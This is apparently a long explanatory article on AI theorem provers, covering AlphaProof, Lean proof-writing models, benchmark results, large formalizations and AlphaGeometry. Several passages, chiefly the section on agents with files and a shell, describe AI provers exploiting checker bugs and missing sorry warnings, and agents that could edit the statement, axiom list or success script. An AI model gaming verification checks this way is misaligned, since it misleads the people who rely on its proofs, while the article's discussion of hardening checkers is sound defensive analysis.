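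The main run used about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Throughout the run, AlphaProof settled a growing share of its training statements and improved on problems it had not seen. Later versions also needed less search. The final network solved about 30% of a set of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations per problem, which early versions could not match even with far more. Lean's rules did not change during the run, so the gain came from the network guiding the search better.

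Provers had been trained on their own successful proofs before AlphaProof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces the approach in Lean to Polu and colleagues, who repeatedly retrained a model on the proofs it had found, and credits AlphaProof with adding an AlphaZero-style value network.

### Learning from variants of one problem

More search helps with some hard problems. For the rest, AlphaProof uses *test-time reinforcement learning*, continuing its training while it works on the particular problem.

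Gemini first writes variants of the target statement, guided by 791 example pairs. Some variants simplify or generalise the target, while others propose a lemma that might help or carry the idea over to a similar setting. A separate program systematically changes the hypotheses and the goal. It might, for instance, restrict a statement about all real numbers to whole numbers. The most promising variants become the starting point for more, over as many as 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. Each one has to be valid Lean, but it need not be true or useful.

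A copy of the main network then trains on the target and its variants, using the same loop as before. It tries to prove or disprove them, learns from its successes and keeps returning to the target until Lean accepts a proof of it. Hubert and colleagues compare this to the mathematician George Pólya's advice to solve a related problem first when stuck.

A fixed network tends to repeat the same mistakes on every attempt. Test-time training updates the network between attempts, so its chance of solving the target can rise from nearly zero. The network can learn even before it solves the target, because it can earn rewards for proofs of easier variants that Lean verifies.

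### Benchmark results

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems. The test portion of miniF2F contains high-school competition problems. Formal-imo contains 258 past IMO problems in algebra, combinatorics and number theory, which experts translated into Lean. PutnamBench-test contains 189 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The team kept the test problems out of the training data and removed any training problems that looked too similar to them.

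| System and average computation per problem | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 80.7% | – | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof with test-time learning, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof with test-time learning, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

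The miniF2F column is not a fair comparison between systems, because AlphaProof used a corrected version of the set and the other figures come from whichever version each team used. The errors in the original set could raise or lower a score, since some statements were false and so impossible to prove, while others had contradictory hypotheses that made them easy. The PutnamBench comparison is more reliable because Hubert and colleagues recalculated the other systems' scores on the same 189 problems from those systems' published proofs, though they did not know how much computation the systems had used.

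The largest compute setting used 360,000 times as much computation as the smallest and solved roughly twice the share of Putnam problems. At 500 TPU-days per problem, running AlphaProof on all of formal-imo would take about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training run. This suggests that much of the best result comes from learning on variants of the test problems.

The PutnamBench scores also measure something narrower than solving the original competition problems. One problem from 2000 is to find the possible values of the sum of the squares of a series of positive numbers that add up to *A*. The Lean version already contains the answer, every number strictly between 0 and *A*², so AlphaProof only had to prove it.

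Results also varied widely by subject. On formal-imo, the setting with the most computation solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. Compared with two TPU-minutes, that setting raised the combinatorics rate by about nine percentage points, from 11.2%, and the algebra rate by 28.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO tested the system on problems that could not have been in its training data, since DeepMind stopped the main training and fixed all the settings before the organisers released them. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The designated judges, the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, had indicated that they mainly cared whether the system could solve the formal problems, and less whether it could translate them. DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2 for the geometry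 problem, P4, because Mathlib lacked much of what Olympiad geometry needs.

The three problems that AlphaProof solved, P1, P2 and P6, all ask for an answer as well as a proof. The experts left a blank for the answer in each Lean statement. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion on the Lean users' chat forum, Wieser (2024) confirmed that AlphaProof had received the statements in this form. He added that the team had taken steps to stop it from filling a blank with something that changed the type of the equation. The published Lean statement of P6 contains the answer, 2, only because the system had already found it.

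Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, proposed 500 candidate answers for each problem that needed one. The team accepted many wrong candidates to make it more likely that the list would include the right answer, and every list did include it.

AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. P1 is to find all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number *n*, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋ is a multiple of *n*, where the brackets mean rounding down. The correct answer is the even whole numbers. If Gemini had proposed all whole numbers, AlphaProof could have refuted this with α = 1 and *n* = 2, because the sum is then 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

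This worked well on P1 and P2, where AlphaProof refuted 99% and 98% of the wrong answers, but it refuted only 7% of those to P6, probably because the form of that question leaves some wrong answers without simple counterexamples. P6 concerns functions *f* on the rational numbers that satisfy a certain condition, and it asks for the smallest *c* such that *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) never takes more than *c* different values. A single function for which the expression takes two values refutes the answer 1. To refute the answer 3, however, AlphaProof would have to prove that a smaller limit works for every such function. That is the hard part of the original problem, and a ten-minute search could not be expected to find the proof.

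Proving the right answers took much longer, with P1, P2 and P6 each needing two to three days of test-time learning. Gowers and Myers read the proofs after Lean had checked them and gave each one full marks. Only five contestants solved P6, the hardest problem that year. AlphaGeometry 2 solved P4 in 19 seconds once it had a formal version. Neither system solved P3 or P5, the two combinatorics problems, and the experts had failed to state P5 in Lean during the first day.

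The four solved problems earned seven points each, for a score of 28 out of 42. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), gold medals started at 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants won one. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who uses Lean, joked in the discussion with Wieser that the students would have solved far more problems in three days. The score is evidence that AlphaProof could find hard proofs, but much weaker evidence of how it compares with a silver medallist.

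The proofs were strange. Another mathematician in the discussion, Floris van Doorn, noticed that the proof of P2 begins with an induction on the number 12, before it has introduced any variables. The first case contains all the substantive reasoning, and the second is then trivial. The induction is valid, so Lean accepts it, and van Doorn thought that a human contestant who wrote this proof would probably get full marks. AlphaProof's reward favours short proofs during training, but each search stops at the first proof it finds, so nothing removes a pointless step afterwards.

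### What has overtaken it

General-purpose models reached gold-medal level a year later. MiniMax's paper *MaxProof* lists Google's Gemini Deep Think as reaching that level on the 2025 IMO, followed by several others. MiniMax claims the same for its own M3 model.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that later formal provers solved most or all of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, while AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. These results are not directly comparable with AlphaProof's 56.1%, because the problems were new and the conditions were different. Numina-Lean-Agent consists of Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding assistant, connected to a set of Lean tools, so it did not need the kind of specialised training that AlphaProof did.

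*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a set of agents in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes and revises a Lean file. In the fullest version, Gemini can send unfinished parts of the proof to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof is useful because it shows that a proposed lemma is false. This version solved nine of the 353 open problems it attempted, all associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

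One of the nine concerns sums of two kinds of number, those whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. In an example run, AlphaProof proved every goal that Gemini sent it except the main one. Gemini then planned a proof of the main goal by splitting it into smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof proved them all.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also retried the nine problems without AlphaProof. A basic agent that had only Gemini and Lean's error messages solved all nine. AlphaProof alone solved none, but it used only tree search, so the result does not show what days of test-time learning on each problem would have achieved. The basic agent also solved none when the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller Gemini models, so the loop of proof attempts and Lean feedback was not enough by itself.

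Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent made little difference to cost on four of the six problems that the paper compares in detail, but it made the agent more efficient on the other two. The fullest version, which also ranks and recombines earlier attempts, cost between a fifth and a half as much as the simpler agents on two of the harder problems and about twice as much on the rest. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose this version for the large run because simple loops had looked weak on competition problems while they were planning it. They now expect its remaining advantage to shrink as language models improve.

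## Language models that write whole Lean proofs

AlphaProof's network suggests one tactic at a time, and Lean runs each suggestion before the search goes further. In many later provers, a language model reasons about the problem in ordinary language and writes a complete Lean proof before Lean checks it.

A model that writes whole proofs needs no search tree or value network, and it can plan the end of a proof before it writes the beginning. But Lean checks the proof only after the model has finished writing it. One wrong lemma name on the third line can make Lean reject a proof whose other fifty lines are sound, so the system's success depends heavily on what it does after a failure.

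### One cycle of writing and repair

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe such a cycle in detail in *MathlibLemma*. Their project looks for "folklore" lemmas, small facts that mathematicians use without comment but that Mathlib lacks, and then tries to prove them.

The model receives a statement with the imports, variable declarations and other context Lean needs to read it. It writes a plan and then the full lemma with its proof, and a server runs Lean on the code. The system accepts the proof if Lean reports no errors and the text passes a screen, which rejects `sorry`, its equivalents and any declaration that adds a new assumption. The model may add helper lemmas if it proves them. If an attempt fails, the system returns the code and Lean's error messages to the model for repair, up to two times. The screen checks only the proof's text, not its axioms, so it could miss a hidden dependence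 on `sorryAx` like the ones that Vamshi and Yang found.

The `swap` theorem shows what an error message adds. Suppose the model writes this:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.left, h.right⟩
```

Lean rejects the proof and points to `h.left`, which proves P where the goal requires a proof of Q. The model only has to swap the two parts. A bare "fail" would not have shown which of the two tactics was wrong or what the error was. In other cases, Lean lists the remaining goals and the hypotheses available for each, or reports that a lemma the model cited does not exist.

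Most of these messages come from elaboration, not the kernel, and they only guide the next attempt. They show where the formal text fails, but not whether the idea behind it could work. A model whose plan depends on a false lemma may just produce one failed tactic after another. A counterexample is much more useful. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project blog, gives an example. Buzzard had two language models write an exposition of a standard theory and gave it to Logos, a company whose tool formalizes mathematics. The tool returned an explicit counterexample to one of the claims, which was indeed wrong. Buzzard had missed the error when he read the document.

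It is less clear how much the wording of Lean's errors helps. Vamshi and Yang compared their search method, which never shows the model an error message, with Prover Agent, which does. Both used the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 as the prover. Prover Agent solved 86.2% of miniF2F with 260 attempts per problem, and the search method solved 87.1% with 256. The two systems differ in other ways, so this does not isolate the effect of the messages, but it does show that a system can reach a similar score by counting Lean's pass-or-fail verdicts. With 256 attempts, the search method makes 16 under each plan, so the count for a plan can take 17 values, while a single verdict can take only two.

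### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Repair alone becomes inefficient as proofs get longer. Suppose a proof has ten parts, and the model gets each part right half the time, independently of the others. The model then gets the whole proof right about once in 1,024 tries. If the system can check and keep each part separately, it needs about two tries per part, or twenty in all.

To split a theorem, the model states some lemmas with `sorry` in place of their proofs and proves the theorem from them. Lean can confirm immediately that the theorem follows from the lemmas. The system then treats each lemma as a new problem, which it can split again. Once no `sorry` is left, Lean checks the assembled proof. A false lemma can't make Lean accept a false theorem, because the lemma can't be proved, but the system can waste a lot of work before the error is found.

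The arithmetic holds only if the model has found the right ten parts, which may be the hardest step. But even a loose form of splitting seems to help. In Vamshi and Yang's search, the model splits only the plan and still writes each Lean proof whole. With 128 attempts per problem, the search raised Goedel-Prover-V2's score on PutnamBench from 22 to 36 of 659 problems. The 128 attempts don't include the extra model calls the search made to propose and rate the steps.

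### Provers of 2025

Vamshi and Yang describe two ways to train a whole-proof model on Lean's verdicts. In *expert iteration*, developers add the proofs that Lean accepted to the training data, retrain the model and repeat. In reinforcement learning, they use the verdicts directly as a reward. Goedel-Prover-V2 uses both methods, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover use reinforcement learning.

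The small versions of these models did far better on school competition problems than on undergraduate ones. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 82.4% of miniF2F with 32 plain attempts per problem, but only 18 of PutnamBench's 659 problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's audited total on PutnamBench was nine.

Other systems of that period use a more elaborate procedure around the model. According to Liu and colleagues, Hilbert and ByteDance's Seed-Prover split problems recursively, while Delta Prover and APOLLO use Lean's error messages to refine the pieces. Delta Prover scored 96% on miniF2F, compared with about 50% for the best systems in 2024.

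Two provers also had trouble getting their proofs accepted. Rute (2025) opened a discussion, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, on the Lean users' forum, where another member, Niels Voss, collected earlier cases. His list includes the DeepSeek proofs that exploited the missing `sorry` warning. It also includes cases where Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle, used compiled computation in its proofs of 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reviewed those steps by hand and concluded they were fine.

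Competition scores are also a poor guide to how well models prove everyday mathematics. Liu and colleagues tested specialised provers and general models on 4,028 of their folklore statements, without letting them search the library. No model proved more than about 19%, but together they proved 37%, because they failed on different lemmas. Some of the statements are probably false, but 78% of a sample of those that no model proved were mathematically sound.

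### Benchmarks in late 2026

General-purpose models now match or beat specialised provers on some of the standard benchmarks. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests models on writing Lean proofs for graduate-level problems. Each problem is scored pass or fail, according to Epoch AI, which republishes the results. On 29 October 2026, three Claude models were tied for first place with a specialised agent, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover*.

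| System | Problems solved | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 | 5 min 48 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | $0.96 | 5 min 51 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | $2.70 | 7 min 58 s |
| Aleph Prover | 100% | $9.35 | 18 min 28 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | $0.23 | 4 min 45 s |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99% | $0.78 | 6 min 20 s |

ProofBench therefore now separates the strongest provers only by cost and speed. PutnamBench seems close to the same point, though the evidence is second-hand. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Seed-Prover 1.5 at 87.9%. By mid-2026 its top entry was 668 solved problems, with no system named.

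Lean's developers host a harder test. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* collects theorems that are difficult to formalize but usually have a published proof. Anyone may submit a solution, and Comparator checks it. Seed-Prover led the leaderboard at the start of June 2026 with 45 problems solved. By late November the set had grown to probably 304 problems, and the leaderboard listed 264 solved by Axiom Prover and 262 by a team called Humanfia. The solved problems range from textbook facts to Wang and Zahl's recent proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

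According to Humanfia's notes, its agents split a theorem into smaller statements, freeze their wording, prove them in parallel and run the official checker at every step. For a theorem in topology that John Pardon published in 2013, the agents used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The result filled 5,271 Lean files, some of which contain code copied or adapted from other projects. The full check took 2 hours 47 minutes on four processors.

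The ranking is poor evidence about which model is best. Teams choose their own models, computing budgets and starting material, and Humanfia's entry is still labelled GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it did not use for this proof. Aristotle is at a particular disadvantage because the organisers usually dropped a problem if a single query to Aristotle could solve it. The leaderboard is much better evidence about what is possible, since every entry had to pass Comparator. Entries get no credit for readable or reusable code.

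### The Erdős counterexample

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) for some constant *C* and all large *n*. This exponent tends to 1 as *n* grows, so the conjecture is false if, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) such pairs.

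An OpenAI model found such sets in May 2026. OpenAI explains that Erdős's own constructions can be understood through the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole. The new argument replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create many more unit distances. It relies on a theorem Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s. Mathematicians with early access checked the argument and believed it, but Buzzard first asked whether anyone had formalized it in Lean.

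Within a week, Logical Intelligence told him that its system had done so. The company says on its website that it formally verified the result. Buzzard and a colleague looked at the code and found that it proved only that the counterexample exists if the deep theorem is true. The proof of that theorem takes more than 100 pages and needs large parts of global class field theory, an area of number theory that nobody had formalized. In 2025 Buzzard had thought that formalizing it was a fantasy.

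Morrison had meanwhile submitted the full claim to lean-eval as a problem, *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, which was still unsolved in mid-June. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced on the Lean forum that he had steered the company's new model, Sol, to a complete proof that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Mathlib has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox and found that it proved hard theorems from class field theory. He describes the code as sometimes horrible and sometimes decent. plby's public repository *Erdos90* holds the model's original proof and a version for lean-eval.

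Lean could accept both formalizations because both are valid proofs, but they prove different things. When a deep theorem is a hypothesis of the final statement, `#print axioms` does not list it, so a reader has to look at the statement to see that the theorem is assumed.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August, Anthropic reported a larger formalization, in which teams of Claude agents using a general-purpose research model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The 13 million lines of Lean follow a known route through Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s, so the work verified existing mathematics rather than producing new results. The run used about six billion output tokens.

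The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, which the agents used to choose what to prove next. Prove2Me stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation, and includes a plain-language description of each statement so that agents can find and reuse earlier results.

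A companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, gives a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. People set some priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line goal. Other agents usually checked whether a lemma was true as stated before work on it began, which caught several false ones early. The agents also corrected each other's plans. On the third day, one agent dropped its proof strategy after another pointed out that it relied on a false claim.

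The agents' estimates of their own progress were poor. On the morning of the fifth day, the estimate in the shared plan was one to three weeks for the rest of one major part of the proof, but the agents finished it that evening. In another case, one agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, and a second agent noticed that its proof would need a theorem that the project had estimated would take months. Claude chose most of these excerpts, and Anthropic did not verify the mathematics in them, so they are illustrations and not a measurement.

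These misjudgements did not affect whether the result was correct. Lean and nanoda separately checked the finished proof, and Comparator confirmed that its statement matches Mathlib's statement of the theorem. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who leads a multi-year project to formalize the same theorem, first thought the email about the proof came from a crank. After reviewing the code, he called it an extraordinary achievement that relies only on the axioms of mathematics.

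### A proposer with files and a shell

Unlike AlphaProof's network, an agent built on a general model can read and write files, run commands and call the checker itself. It may also have all three kinds of self-knowledge to some degree. The Fermat agents doubted their own claims and predicted how long lemmas would take. A general model's training data may include descriptions of language models, the source code of Lean and reports of its bugs.

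The kernel still checks only the proof term, so the rule for acceptance does not change, but the checker needs more protection. AlphaProof could not alter the statement it had to prove, but an agent with file access might edit the statement, the list of permitted axioms or the script that reports success. The agent therefore must not have access to Comparator's challenge file or the machine that runs the final check.

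Knowledge of the checker can also help an agent bypass it. In Rute's discussion, the mathematician Timothy Chow distinguishes deliberate deceivers from models that have no harmful intent but are good at finding and exploiting subtle bugs. Ramana Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture may be an example of the second, since he could not rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. A proof checker also does not monitor an agent's other actions on the computer.

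The person who receives the proof faces a similar risk, because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary commands. Buzzard faced this risk in July 2026, when another mathematician sent him a 12-page argument from Sol, presented as an answer to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. The argument was meant to show that there is a *group scheme* of order 4, a geometric relative of a finite group, that is not "killed by 4" as an ordinary group of that size would be. Buzzard refused to read AI-generated mathematics in ordinary language and asked for Lean instead. Four hours later, he had a 1,076-line file that Claude Fable had written.

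Buzzard first scanned the file for code that might damage his computer. Then he compiled it and confirmed that the statement used only Mathlib's concepts and expressed the intended claim. All of this took him less than five minutes because Mathlib already defined the objects involved. If the file had included its own definition of a group scheme, he would have had to check that definition too.

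## AlphaGeometry: a model proposes points and an engine does the deduction

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for plane geometry. A deduction engine does all the reasoning, and a language model only suggests additions to the figure, usually one new point at a time. This gives the model much less freedom than one that writes whole Lean files.

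### Adding a midpoint

The engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies its rules until they yield nothing new. The resulting set of facts is the *deduction closure*. If the closure contains the goal, the search ends. Otherwise the model proposes an *auxiliary construction*, such as a midpoint or the intersection of two lines, and the engine computes the closure of the larger figure. These steps can repeat for up to 16 rounds.

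Trinh and colleagues illustrate the loop with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine cannot prove this from the triangle alone, so the model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then use the facts that BD = DC and that D lies on BC. Triangles ABD and ACD share AD, so they have three pairs of equal sides and are congruent. The angles at B and C are therefore equal.

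Adding D assumes nothing about the triangle, because every segment has a midpoint. D therefore exists in any figure that fits the problem, and any conclusion about A, B and C that holds with D also holds without it. If the model had suggested the midpoint of AB, the engine would have derived a few more true facts, probably missed the goal, and needed another suggestion. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead the engine to prove a false theorem.

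This safety depends on the narrow format of the suggestions. AlphaGeometry defines a point by at most two conditions. The midpoint of BC uses both, since it lies on BC and is equally far from B and C. A third condition could add an unproved assumption about the figure. Introducing "the midpoint D of BC, with AD perpendicular to BC" would assume that AB = AC, since no other triangle has such a point. Even two conditions can fail to define a point, for example when they place it at the intersection of two parallel lines. The program draws each figure with numerical coordinates, so it can detect when a point does not exist in that drawing.

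### Rules and linear equations

One of the engine's two parts applies geometric rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one", like the rule about congruent triangles. Each fact is a relation among named points, such as two segments being equal, three points lying on a line, or four points lying on a circle.

The other part handles angles, ratios and lengths. It represents each line by its direction, the angle it makes with the horizontal, ignoring multiples of 180 degrees. The angle between two lines is then the difference of their directions, so an equality between angles is a linear equation. Taking logarithms makes equalities between ratios linear too, so AB:CD = EF:GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, finds the equalities that follow. For example, *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* gives *a* + *c* = 2*b*, and *d*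 − *c* = *a* − *d* gives *a* + *c* = 2*d*, so *b* = *d*.

The rules then use the new equalities, and the two parts alternate until neither finds anything new, usually within seconds or minutes on ordinary processors. The rules alone solved 7 of the 30 Olympiad problems on which Trinh and colleagues tested the system, and the rules and algebra together solved 14.

### Training on random figures

Very few human geometry proofs are machine-readable, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. A program built nearly a billion random figures, and the engine derived what it could from each. For every derived fact, a *traceback* procedure worked backwards through the proof to find a small set of premises sufficient to prove it. After removing duplicates, the team had about 100 million theorems with proofs.

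Traceback also shows which points are auxiliary. Suppose the engine proves that a line HA is perpendicular to BC, and its proof uses two other points, D and E. If H, A, B and C can be constructed without D and E, the theorem can be stated without them. The training example therefore puts D and E in the solution instead of the problem, so the model learns to propose them. About 9 million of the theorems have such auxiliary points.

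The model has 151 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as AlphaProof's network. It trained first on all the proofs and then on the 9 million with auxiliary points. Without the first stage, the system solved 21 of the 30 test problems; with both stages, it solved 25. Learning to predict the engine's deductions apparently helps the model find points that this engine can use.

### Two generations of results

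The 30 problems come from International Mathematical Olympiads since 2000. AlphaGeometry solved 25, against 10 for the previous best program. An average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. The human figure is approximate because it converts partial marks into fractions of a problem. Contestants also read the questions in ordinary language, but people had translated them for the program. A coach of the US team recommended full marks for the program's solutions to the geometry problems of 2000 and 2015.

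Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, tested a second version on all the International Mathematical Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which they split into 50 problems. It solved 42, compared with 27 for the first version and 40.9 for an average gold medallist. Part of the gain came from extending the language used to state problems, which raised the share the system could express from 66% to 88%. The extended language covers questions that ask for the size of an angle, linear equations between distances, and problems about the path a point follows as others move.

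The engine also became more than 300 times faster, and it can now handle two names for one point. Suppose it is hard to prove directly that the intersection X of lines *a* and *b* lies on a circle. The model can suggest a point X′ where *a* meets the circle, and it may be easier for the engine to prove that X′ lies on *b*. Then X and X′ are both the intersection of *a* and *b*, so they are the same point, and X lies on the circle.

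The new search runs several searches in parallel, with different configurations and models of different sizes. When one fails, it saves the facts that the engine proved about the original figure so that the others can use them. Sharing these facts is safe because, as when D was added, they remain true without the points that helped to prove them. The model also receives a list of relations that hold in the numerical drawing but that the engine has not proved. These relations can only influence which points it suggests.

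### How much the language model adds

Wu's method, an algebraic procedure from the 1970s, needs no suggested points. It gives the points coordinates, turns the premises and the goal into polynomial equations, and checks whether the goal follows from the premises. In principle it can settle any geometric statement about equalities. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) says few provers use it because its proofs hold little interest for human readers and its calculations need a lot of time and memory.

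Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method, the previous best program, solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) translated the problems again in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, and the method solved 15, 14 of them in less than five seconds each on a laptop. They could not translate four of the problems, and the laptop ran out of memory on the other 11. Two of the 15 were problems that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve.

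Other work keeps the engine but replaces the language model. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, added points at random and solved 25 problems. They then favoured points that look promising in the numerical drawing, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle. This raised the total to 28, still without a neural network.

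| System | Source of the added points | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | None | 14 |
| Wu's method | None | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with GPT-4 | General language model | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with older heuristics | Fixed templates | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine and Wu's method | None | 21 |
| *Euclid-Omni* (2026) | Model trained on 100,000 problems | 22 |
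| AlphaGeometry | Model trained on 100 million problems | 25, one with a flawed proof |
| Duan and colleagues, random | Random choice | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues, heuristic | Coincidences in the drawing | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Several Gemini-based models | 30 |

The table doesn't show that AlphaGeometry's model was no better than chance, because nobody in this comparison ran the model and random choice on the same engine. Duan and colleagues wrote their own engine, which is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and also accepts two names for one point. On a harder set of 409 problems, AlphaGeometry solved 43%, random points 50% and the heuristics up to 70%, but AlphaGeometry ran with a much narrower search than in its original tests. On the 136 hardest of these problems, AlphaGeometry and the smaller of the two random runs each solved 15.

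Still, the results suggest that the engine contributes much of the system's ability. It reduces the search for a proof to a search for a few points, and random sampling often finds them because there are few useful kinds of point. Even a trained model depends on repeated attempts. Without a search tree, AlphaGeometry 2's models solved 2 of 26 problems that need auxiliary points when limited to their most likely suggestion, and 9 when allowed 32 suggestions. Learning probably matters most on harder problems that need several points in combination. AlphaGeometry 2 is the only system in the table to solve all 30 problems, although its faster engine must have contributed too.

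### Facts read from the drawing

Textbook proofs often rely on the figure to show which side of a line a point lies on, and so does AlphaGeometry. Its engine reads some conditions from the numerical drawing, such as whether two points are distinct or whether two triangles have the same orientation. These readings are certain only for the figure drawn, so if a condition varies among the figures the problem allows, the proof covers just one case. *LeanGeo* (2025) gives an example where systems like AlphaGeometry treat a single case and Lean requires all of them.

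In *Newclid*, Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) examined AlphaGeometry's code and found some of these checks hidden in functions that its proofs did not mention. The published proof of a 2009 Olympiad problem adds one of the two points where a pair of circles meet. The program picked that point at random, and two steps of the proof would be false for the other one. The theorem still holds, because a prover may choose either point, but the proof omits this choice. AlphaGeometry 2 writes such conditions as explicit steps.

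Sicca and colleagues also argued that this kind of engine could not solve two of the 30 problems. In one, from 2021, a point D must lie inside a triangle, and they claimed that the conclusion fails when D is outside. AlphaGeometry's language could not express "inside", so a purely symbolic proof would cover both cases and would therefore be wrong. The reasoning is sound, but they were too pessimistic, since AlphaGeometry 2 solved both problems. Duan and colleagues also published a proof of the other one, from 2008. Wu's method had already proved the 2021 problem from equations, which do not distinguish inside from outside either, so I doubt that D's position matters as much as Sicca and colleagues thought.

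Duan and colleagues found a more serious fault in AlphaGeometry's published solution to a 2020 problem. The ninth step assumes that three points lie on a line, which the proof never establishes. They suspect a programming error and credit AlphaGeometry with 24 solved problems instead of 25. The language model only proposes points, so the fault must lie in the engine or in the code that writes out its proofs. According to *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026), nobody has formally proved the engine sound. Duan and colleagues had an Olympiad gold medallist check the proofs from their own program by hand.

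### When the engine stalls

If the closure does not contain the goal, the goal may be false, the figure may need another point, or the engine may need another rule. Sicca and colleagues found that AlphaGeometry's engine lacked some basic facts, such as that all points on a circle are equally far from its centre. It also could not use Pythagoras' theorem. They added four auxiliary points by hand to a 2008 problem that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve, but the original engine still could not find a proof. It found one after they also added two elementary rules about circles.

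The drawing gives some protection against false goals. Before starting, the program checks numerically that the goal holds, and if it doesn't, redraws the figure with new coordinates. AlphaGeometry repeated this without limit, so a false goal could keep it running forever. The version by Sicca and colleagues stops after 10,000 drawings. Neither program proves that the goal is false.

Of the eight problems that AlphaGeometry 2 left unsolved, six involve inequalities or an arbitrary number of points, which its language cannot express. The other two involve advanced techniques, such as inversion, that its engine lacks. Chervonyi and colleagues think the engine could in theory solve both without them, but only with longer proofs and more added points.

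### Moving geometry into Lean

A separate geometry engine adds a second program to the trusted base. *Euclean* (2026) objects to this and argues for stating geometry with Mathlib's ordinary definitions instead. Hubert and colleagues found that gaps in Mathlib often made that impractical in 2024.

*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works entirely in Lean. Its agents plan a proof, split it into lemmas and turn suitable parts into algebra. Conventional algebra software then looks for a *certificate*, which is a calculation showing that the goal follows from the premises, and Lean's kernel checks it.

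The system translated 43 past Olympiad problems into Lean and proved 29 of the resulting statements. The other 14 were faulty translations, which it refuted with counterexamples that Lean checked. After experts corrected those statements, it proved them all.

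## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: programs scored by an evaluator

Lean and AlphaGeometry's engine check proofs. FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve mostly work on finding the largest or smallest object of some kind, where a program can score each candidate.

### One function to evolve

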